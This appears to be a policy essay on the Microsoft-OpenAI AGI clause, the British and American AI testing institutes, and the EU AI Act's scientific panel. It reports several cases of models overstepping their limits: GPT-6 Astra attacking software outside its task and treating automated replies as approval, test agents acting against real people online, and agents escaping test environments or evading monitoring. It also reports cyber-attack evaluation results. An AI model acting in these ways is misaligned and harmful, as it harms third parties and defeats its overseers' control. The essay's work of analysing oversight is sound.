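Microsoft had a strong bargaining position because OpenAI needed its approval, under the 2019 terms, to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that can pursue a public purpose alongside profit. A large investment led by the Japanese firm SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of the year. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* estimates that up to $10 billion was at risk. In September the companies signed a non-binding memorandum, which Microsoft (2025) announced in a few lines that did not mention AGI. The full agreement followed on 28 October.

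OpenAI (2025) announced that once it declared AGI, an independent expert panel would verify the declaration. Some of Microsoft's rights depended on that process and others ran to a fixed date:

| Term of the agreement | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's IP | At AGI |
| Exclusive sale of OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to developers who build them into their own software | At AGI |
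| OpenAI's payment of a share of its revenue to Microsoft | When the panel verified AGI, with payments spread over a longer period |
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first |
| Limits on the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI from OpenAI's IP | When OpenAI declared AGI |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | After 2032, whether or not they had reached AGI |

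The last row shows how much the companies had already weakened the clause. Under the old terms, a declaration of AGI would have denied Microsoft the AGI system itself, but the new terms let Microsoft use that system through 2032, "with appropriate safety guardrails". If the panel had verified AGI, Microsoft would have lost access to research methods, including models that OpenAI built only for internal use. It would have kept access to the architecture and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of OpenAI's other models.

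The panel's verdict still had financial consequences. The companies have not published the revenue share, but Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*, summarising The Information, puts it at 20%. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was more than $20 billion, so the share would come to at least $4 billion a year. If the panel had taken three months longer to reach a positive verdict, OpenAI would have owed Microsoft roughly another $1 billion.

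### What the public knew about the panel

OpenAI and Microsoft did not disclose the panel's members or how they would choose them, as *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* noted on the day of the announcement. They also published no criteria. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* adds that Altman and Nadella did not share a definition of AGI or a timeline for it when they appeared on a podcast together.

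OpenAI's announcement left the declaration of AGI to OpenAI and gave the panel only the task of verifying it. Some coverage added details the companies had not given. Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation* reported that the companies would set up the panel jointly, that it would work transparently, and that it would take over the power to declare AGI.

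The panel could block a premature declaration by OpenAI, but the published terms did not let it begin an inquiry itself or let Microsoft request one. If OpenAI had built AGI and chosen not to say so, the panel would have had nothing to verify. This gap may not have worried Microsoft, because OpenAI had good financial reasons to declare early, but it was a serious flaw for anyone else who wanted to know whether AGI existed.

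The companies also did not say publicly what access the experts would have to OpenAI's models, how many experts had to agree, or how long they could take. They did not say whether OpenAI could resubmit its claim if the panel rejected it, as a coastal state can when it disagrees with the seabed commission, or whether the losing side could go to court.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* objected that the companies with the most at stake were making the decision. The criticism of the secrecy is fair, but the two companies wanted opposite verdicts, so each had a reason to reject experts who favoured the other. A developer that pays for its own evaluation has no opponent to challenge its choice of experts. The rivalry protected the public less, because the companies could settle between themselves and leave the question of AGI unanswered.

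### Two months from "unchanged" to gone

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's main competitor in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to make clear that their agreement still stood (OpenAI, 2026). They said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged, but they did not include the definition in the statement.

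Exactly two months later, the companies amended the contract. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence to its models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would stop paying a share of its own revenue to OpenAI.

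The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause is no longer in force, and notes that The Verge reached the same conclusion. The inference is sound for the revenue share, which now has an end date, and for exclusivity, which has already ended, but less certain for Microsoft's access to research methods. Under the October terms, that access was to end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, and the April announcement does not say whether this changed. The contract could still include some version of the panel, though the panel would have much less to decide.

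The companies said they wanted to simplify the partnership and make it more predictable. They did not say that the panel was unworkable or that they had failed to agree on its members. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, unrelated to AGI, to end Microsoft's exclusivity. Under the February terms, Azure still had to host much of what OpenAI developed with Amazon.

The trial that made the 2019 contract public did not test the contract's definition of AGI, and no court has had to decide what "most economically valuable work" means. Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that "this isn't a technical case", according to The Information.

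### Why dates are easier to agree on

A panel applying the 2019 definition would have had to interpret it first. Suppose desk work accounts for 55% of wages and 45% of hours worked, and a system does all of it better than people but can't do any physical work. The system would outperform humans at most work measured by wages, but not by hours. The experts could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the system was AGI. They would also have had to decide whether to compare the system with an average worker or an excellent one, and whether it is "highly autonomous" if an engineer has to step in once a day.

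The seabed commission has similar trouble with terms such as "submarine ridge", but its treaty at least gives a formula for most of its work. Any decision by the AGI panel about what a word meant could have moved billions of dollars from one company to the other. The losing company would have had good reason to attack the panel's methods, members or reading of the contract.

The companies could have chosen a narrower trigger, such as a set score on a named test under stated conditions. That would have left less to interpret, though they could still have argued over how to compute the score. It would also have given OpenAI a reason to train its models for that test. Nadella had raised a related worry in February 2025, when he described a company claiming an AGI milestone as "just nonsensical benchmark hacking".

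OpenAI's view of AGI also made a single trigger awkward. In March 2025 the company wrote that it no longer expected AGI to arrive in one discontinuous moment and saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is gradual, any date on which a panel declares that AGI has arrived is partly arbitrary. Around the time of the October agreement, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" at that point. Two companies that divide revenue based on such a milestone need to define it beforehand, even if a research laboratory can wait.

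The end of 2030 is a date that neither company can dispute or move. Investors can also estimate what the payments are worth if they know when they will stop. Under the October terms, OpenAI's payments might have ended within a year or two, or continued indefinitely if the panel never verified AGI. In April, OpenAI gave up the chance of an early exit in return for a cap and a fixed end date. Microsoft gave up its exclusivity but could count on payments through 2030, or until they reached the cap, even if AGI arrived first. This reading of the bargain fits the terms the companies published, though they have not described it this way.

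Fixed dates do not adjust if the technology develops faster than expected. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft will hold a licence to it for four more years, which the 2019 clause was meant to prevent. The companies had already conceded this in October 2025, when they extended Microsoft's licence to models built after AGI.

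## Government AI testing institutes in Britain and the United States

Government testers in Britain and the United States have made many findings about real models, but no law or contract sets the consequences of those findings. By contrast, OpenAI and Microsoft made billions of dollars depend on a finding that, as far as outsiders know, their panel never made.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test the most capable models, sometimes before their public release. Neither can license, certify or ban a model.

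### Access by agreement

AISI is a research organisation inside a government department, and developers give it access to unreleased models voluntarily. Its publications list includes voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind from December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026. AISI can test open-weight models without permission because their developers publish the trained weights, but it can download them only when everyone else can. In 2026 it found that two of these models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

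AISI mostly publishes test results, research on how to test, and software for other evaluators. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, drew on two years of tests. The report was "not intended to make policy recommendations", according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI does, however, help developers fix the weaknesses it finds. Between one generation of models and the next, the time its staff needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. This help is valuable, but AISI sometimes ends up testing safeguards it has advised on. The WTO's judges objected to a similar but more serious overlap of roles when JECFA's scientists assessed criticism of their own work.

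In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave as Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026) praised AISI's roughly one hundred technical experts. He began with the story of the country's first four factory inspectors, whom the government appointed in 1833 because it had been unable to enforce its child labour laws. The comparison is awkward because AISI, unlike the inspectors, has no act of Parliament to enforce. Narayan promised that the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

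CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the US Department of Commerce that develops technical standards. In December 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it tested OpenAI's o1 model jointly with its British counterpart. The two institutes worked together again in July 2026 and found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

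On 29 September, President Trump ordered the executive branch to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", as LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* reports. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

CAISI's other work also depends on agreement. Its partnership with the company Scale AI produced DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that when Scale ran about 30 models on the test, they answered most questions even when they had identified them as potentially dangerous.

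In October, CAISI and two security agencies published ten practices for companies whose AI agents might slip out of control during training or testing. NIST calls the document voluntary. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, it advises companies to start or resume training or deployment only if their senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. Developers therefore decide both how much risk is acceptable and whether to proceed.

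### Three findings and the releases they followed

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It did not release the model publicly because the model could expose weaknesses in computer systems, and it started a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. AISI published its results about a week later.

The hardest test that Mythos Preview passed was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. It failed a second simulation, of an industrial site, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure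 revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

The simulated company had no staff watching for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Around the end of April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of its multi-step attacks. OpenAI made the model publicly available. Sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that no catastrophe followed. The two developers received similar findings from the same institute and made opposite decisions. Such differences should be expected when no rule governs how developers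 respond to a finding, and neither company had to explain why its decision differed from the other's.

Before OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, AISI tested the model in a simulation that touched no real systems, with its cyber safeguards switched off. The test mainly examined whether Astra would stay within the limits of its task, rather than how capable it was. Astra carried out a complete attack on software outside those limits in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. It still occasionally carried out such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit.

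Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had recognised in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The test's main weakness is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI said only that Astra could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

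AISI's full account appeared on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began. Some of the results were already public in early September, when *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, discussed them.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. In the latest finding, from 1 December, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, the fastest of which cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

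These results also have limits. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists missing safeguards, the absence of human defenders and a security feature that AISI had to turn off for technical reasons. A mistake in the simulated network's router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. However, AISI thinks larger budgets or a human guide could make the models perform better.

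| Model | What the developer decided | When AISI published its account |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic announced it on 7 April and kept it from the public | Mid-April |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September | 28 September |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI released it in mid-November | 1 December |

All three accounts came out after the developer had acted. OpenAI could still have used the results, since AISI tested both Astra models before release. The company said it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested had, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The delay matters more for customers, legislators and other governments, who could not read AISI's full account until it was too late to object to the release.

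AISI's findings also inform security advice, which companies can follow whatever OpenAI does with its model. After the December result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations that any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, and that they should disconnect systems that don't need to be online.

### What the June order says

The American review of unreleased models is based on a White House executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order's section on new models covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so it would not apply to a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen.

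The order leaves the threshold for a "covered frontier model" to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, who must consult several other officials. The government shares the results of its classified tests with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not mention CAISI. NIST, CAISI's parent, appears only through the Secretary of Commerce, whom the agencies in charge must consult.

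A developer can first ask the government whether a model in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. All of this is optional. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, and technology companies had pushed for 14, according to an AFP report published by NDTV, *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*.

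Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases a model "to other trusted partners", which is more specific than the "planned release" in the AFP report. The order sets no interval between release to those partners and release to the public, so a company could give the government access for 30 days, then its partners for one day, then everyone else, and still comply.

The order doesn't specify what happens after a bad result. It doesn't require the developer to delay, add safeguards or explain itself, or the government to object. It does direct the Department of Homeland Security to help hospitals, small banks and utilities get tools for cyber defence, including covered models "where appropriate". The label's only practical effect under the text is therefore to give some defenders earlier access.

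The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but stresses how much institutional machinery it creates. Outsiders cannot judge how that machinery works. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that it had not disclosed the document, the metrics or a starting date. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

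Some secrecy makes sense, because attackers would learn something from a published test of hacking ability, and developers could train their models to pass it. Neither is a reason to keep secret the rules on who reviews a model and what the reviewers may do with the results.

### Two interventions outside the framework

The government stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after Trump signed the order, while the framework was still unwritten. The order had ruled out any licensing requirement based on its section on new models, but its closing provisions preserved all the powers agencies already had by law, including control over exports.

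Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. The directive applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*, an entry in the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, cites only Anthropic's statement, which it marks as an unofficial source. Public knowledge of the directive therefore comes mainly from Anthropic, which disputed it.

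Anthropic said that by the evening of 12 June the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, which had come from outside the official pre-launch testing. CAISI's later examination of the safeguards contributed to ending the dispute, but CAISI had no recognised role in the decision to begin it.

Much less is public about the second case, which concerned OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that fears about cyberattacks forced officials into "improvised regulation" twice that summer, restricting or delaying access first to Anthropic's models and then to GPT-5.6. It does not say whether officials ordered OpenAI to hold back or asked it to, or which law they relied on. The intervention did not hold the company back for long, since OpenAI was rolling out the next generation by early September.

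These episodes weaken one argument for testers without powers, that they let a country learn about AI without restricting it. The United States had a tester with no authority to forbid anything and a president opposed to licensing, yet it still forced a product off the market overnight. A licensing law might have required written reasons and a chance to reply. The June order gives companies neither, and it states that it creates no right enforceable against the government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal agency that can block a release from its first day, which is less surprising given his company's experience in June.

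### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, a few days after leading developers signed a voluntary White House accord on safety. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

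The force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) adds that the force will review how agencies learn about breaches, jailbreaks and other failures, and how they could respond better, including under existing powers. Its role is to coordinate and advise, and the announcement gives it neither a laboratory nor a formal duty to consider CAISI's findings.

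Clayton has so far sounded both stricter and more relaxed than the existing framework. In an interview on 30 September, he rejected a pause in development and said that existing consumer protection and product liability laws could deal with harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. On 17 October he said that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reports that the force is considering requiring developers to report incidents. The idea stems partly from a case in which Anthropic agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests.

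Under mandatory reporting, the government would learn about things that had already gone wrong, but a developer would not have to submit a model for testing or wait for the result.

### The case for a tester without powers

The best argument for AISI's arrangement is the access it gets. OpenAI let government researchers run an unreleased model with its protections off. Few companies would willingly do that for an agency that could use the results to fine them or stop a launch. A legislature could compel access, but a company would then have reason to hand over the minimum and have its lawyers contest the rest. Evaluators need more than the minimum because a model's score depends heavily on the tools and computing budget they can give it.

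Candour is another advantage, and AISI's response to its worst mistake suggests it takes candour seriously. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine test. In 10 of 122 runs, agents under test had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI published an incident report, in which it counted 19 such actions, and later examined why Mythos 5 had been involved. A regulator that punished developers for the same failure would have found that report harder to write. The incident also shows that testing dangerous models is dangerous whether or not the tester has legal powers.

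AISI can also move quickly. It published its results on Mythos Preview about a week after the model was announced, without a hearing or consultation. A body whose findings could block a product would have to give the developer time to respond, as nuclear test inspectors would with an inspected state.

Developers can end their arrangement with AISI whenever they like. AISI has no equivalent of the rule that lets the IAEA's board act when inspectors cannot verify what they need to. If a company declined to submit its next model, AISI could say so publicly, but it would probably hesitate to criticise a company whose cooperation it wanted back. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, writes that AISI is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

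Ministers have not tried to remove that dependence. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The same day, at his request, AISI published its two directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also wrote that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. If they are right, it is hard to see why companies should remain free to refuse access to those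 systems.

The past year at CAISI is better evidence that these institutes are exposed to politics. *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report published by América TeVé, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems. It has published guidance since then, but Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that the assessments have not resumed.

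Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISI's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be right, but more attention and money would offer little reassurance if the assessments stayed unpublished.

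AISI also sits inside a government department, and Burnham saw its findings before the public did in December. So far it has kept publishing, including results that embarrass companies whose goodwill it needs. But this depends on ministers wanting the results published. A law requiring each institute to publish its findings by a fixed date would protect both institutes from a less willing minister, without giving either one power over the release of AI systems.

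## The European Union's scientific panel on AI

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, allows the regulator to fine a developer that refuses to let it test a model, whereas developers can legally withhold their models from the British and American institutes. The act also gives independent scientists a formal way to warn the regulator about a model, though they can't restrict the model themselves.

The European Union's Scientific Panel of Independent Experts advises the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It deals mainly with general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and especially with those that pose "systemic risk", meaning they could cause harm on a large scale. It is separate from the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

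| Articles of the AI Act | Who acts | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | The panel | Advise on risks, test methods and the classification of models |
| 90 | The panel | Send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal warning about a general-purpose model |
| 51 and 52 | The Commission | Classify a model as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties |
| 91 and 92 | The Commission, through the AI Office | Demand documents and evaluate the model |
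| 93 | The Commission | Require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model |
| 101 | The Commission | Fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Office tests models for the European Commission, which also decides what to do about them, much as the US Environmental Protection Agency both assesses and regulates chemicals. The scientific panel is more independent than the office, although the Commission appoints its members and provides its staff.

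### The sixty experts

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps the panel at 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of those countries should have at least one member and can have no more than three. Members may not work for an AI company or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They declare their interests, including relevant family ties, and the secretariat publishes the declarations.

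The European Commission announced all 60 appointments on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. The members include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. They nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair.

The Commission had planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025, a year before most of its own enforcement powers began, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The panel did not meet until that year was almost over.

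### A number in place of a judgement

Under the law, as published in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. Because experts could argue for months about whether a model qualifies, the law presumes that it does once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication).

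By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold of 10²⁵. With 17 trillion tokens, it would need 1.02 × 10²⁵ and cross the threshold. The extra two trillion tokens would probably make little difference to what the model could do.

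Counting operations is useful because developers can do it before a model exists, since they have to reserve the computing power in advance, according to the Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*). A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will do so.

The European Commission's *Article 52* lets a developer rebut the presumption by sending arguments with this notification. The developer has to show that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. If a training run went badly, for example, the developer might show that the model did no better than much smaller ones. The developer has the burden of proof, so doubt about the model's abilities counts against the developer, just as doubt about missing nuclear material can count against a state under IAEA safeguards.

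The threshold can also miss dangerous models, because better algorithms produce the same abilities with fewer operations. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the panel, using criteria that include the model's size, its training data and its number of users.

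The Commission mostly depends on developers to report their own figures. Three civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, have asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a company sells a model called Heron in Europe. It trained Heron with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold for notifying the Commission. Several panel members test the public version and find that it can take over a simulated hospital network more reliably than models above the threshold.

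Panel members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but they can't demand a company's internal documents. The rapporteur, the member who leads a task, can ask the AI Office to obtain documents if a third of the panel agrees. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and must give reasons if it refuses. It isn't clear whether members working on their own initiative would have a rapporteur to make such a request.

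An alert has to name the company's contact point, describe the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel must have reason to suspect either that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk. A majority of the whole panel must approve the alert, so it needs 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled.

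After the vote, Heron's maker has the same right to sell it as before. The working rules give the company no right to be heard at this stage, which is reasonable while the alert has no legal effect on the company. For the same reason, the company probably couldn't challenge the alert itself in court.

The AI Office must evaluate the alert and decide within two weeks whether to act. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks don't start until it has the answer. It can close the alert without acting, and it does not have to tell the panel why. If it decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. Three panel members then advise the Commission on the measures.

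The AI Office then demands documents and runs its own evaluation of Heron. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Office to request all the access the company's own employees have, including the source code and trained weights. The Office can also make the company switch off logging so the company can't watch the tests. Few voluntary testing agreements would give an evaluator these powers.

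The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate Heron, including members of the panel. The company may object in writing if it doubts an expert's independence. But the rules on choosing experts do not expressly exclude a panel member who voted for the alert. After the trouble over JECFA's scientists in the hormone dispute, the Commission would be wise to choose evaluators who had no part in the alert.

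If the evaluation supports the panel, the Commission can designate Heron as a model with systemic risk, which turns a scientific statement into a legal one. The company then has to assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. It can ask the Commission to reassess the designation after six months if it has new reasons, and can also challenge the designation in the EU's courts.

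The only alerts that Article 52 links to designation are those on the first ground, a concrete risk. This is odd, because the second ground is the one about classification. It probably makes little difference, since the Commission can always designate a model on its own initiative.

Heron is still on sale, and the Commission has to take a further step under Article 93 to restrict it. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission can begin proceedings to fine it. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company receives the documents that the findings mention, with secrets removed, but has no right to the panel's internal papers, so it might never learn what the members who voted against the alert said. If the Commission imposes a fine, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

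The Commission can order a model off the market before it opens proceedings, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and evidence that the company appears to have broken the Act. An alert about a dangerous ability would therefore not be enough by itself.

### Four months of questions

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that this includes the power to evaluate models before release. In late August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about safety, security and independent evaluation, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

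In the autumn the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had broken out of test environments. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there were, which affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* dates the companies' replies to 24 November. In early December the Commission was still assessing them, a spokesperson told Bloomberg.

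By then, no qualified alert, dispute over a designation or order restricting a model had become public. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control and AI systems that improve themselves, according to the European Commission. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about the incidents before announcing them. The panel's silence is therefore not necessarily a failure, since the regulator did not need an alert to learn of them.

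The main obstacle now is legal. The AI Act exempts some research done before a product goes on sale, but it also requires developers of systemic-risk models to manage risks that arise during development. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The panel can explain how the agents got out and whether better precautions would have stopped them, but it can't settle how far the exemption extends.

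Some campaigners wanted the Commission to move faster. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that presses for stricter enforcement, said that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. A Commission official instead promised a "constructive dialogue" with developers (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). After four months, asking questions before imposing penalties still looks defensible, especially while the law's reach is uncertain, but it would be harder to defend if the Commission let another summer of similar incidents pass without a decision.

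### Independence, pay and workload

Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, criticised the panel's national quotas before the Commission had chosen any members. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have a suitable expert. He wanted specialists who had worked outside the big companies to uncover the abilities and risks of general-purpose models. The rules did allow the Commission to leave a country out if it had no qualified applicant, or if including one would leave gaps in the panel's expertise.

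The Commission appointed one member each from Malta and Cyprus. Eleven of the panel's 60 members come from outside the countries that count towards the four-fifths quota, one fewer than the quota allows. The quota therefore probably did little to restrict the choice of members, though the rule of one member per country may have restricted it more.

The specialists Zenner wanted can have conflicts of interest, because outside testers often work under contract with the companies whose models they test. The panel's rules exclude anyone whose current contract could affect their independence, but they don't require a gap between leaving an AI company and joining the panel. The rules for appointing evaluators are stricter and require the Commission to consider contracts from at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared ownership, management and staff. The Commission could reasonably apply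 the same test to panel members who draft alerts. A complete ban on past ties would go too far, since it would exclude many of the people who know how these companies work.

The pay rules are a less obvious problem. Members receive fees only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so an expert who spends weeks on an alert of their own gets only expenses. Most members have university jobs and could still warn of an obvious danger, but the arrangement discourages the slow, speculative work that might uncover a subtler one. Paying for alerts that a majority of the panel supports would cost very little.

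The panel also has a lot to do. Besides watching for risks, its members advise on test methods and classification and help national authorities. The AI Office can refuse those authorities' requests if the panel lacks capacity. The Commission has added 38 people to the AI Office, according to Financial Express. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission has also hired outside specialists, including METR, an American research group that tests AI systems, to help it spot models evading human oversight. Contractors can take on some of the panel's work, but they have no power to issue alerts the Commission hasn't asked for.

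An analyst named Farrell wants to strengthen the panel and combine British technical expertise with the EU's regulatory power, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. Letting the panel suspend a model would be a mistake, because hearings would then delay its alerts. A better reform would be to make the AI Office publicly explain why it closed an alert, leaving out anything that could help an attacker. The secretariat has to publish most of the panel's opinions and recommendations, but the transparency rules don't explicitly mention alerts, so the AI Office might be able to dismiss a warning without the public knowing.

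### Certificates that the law requires

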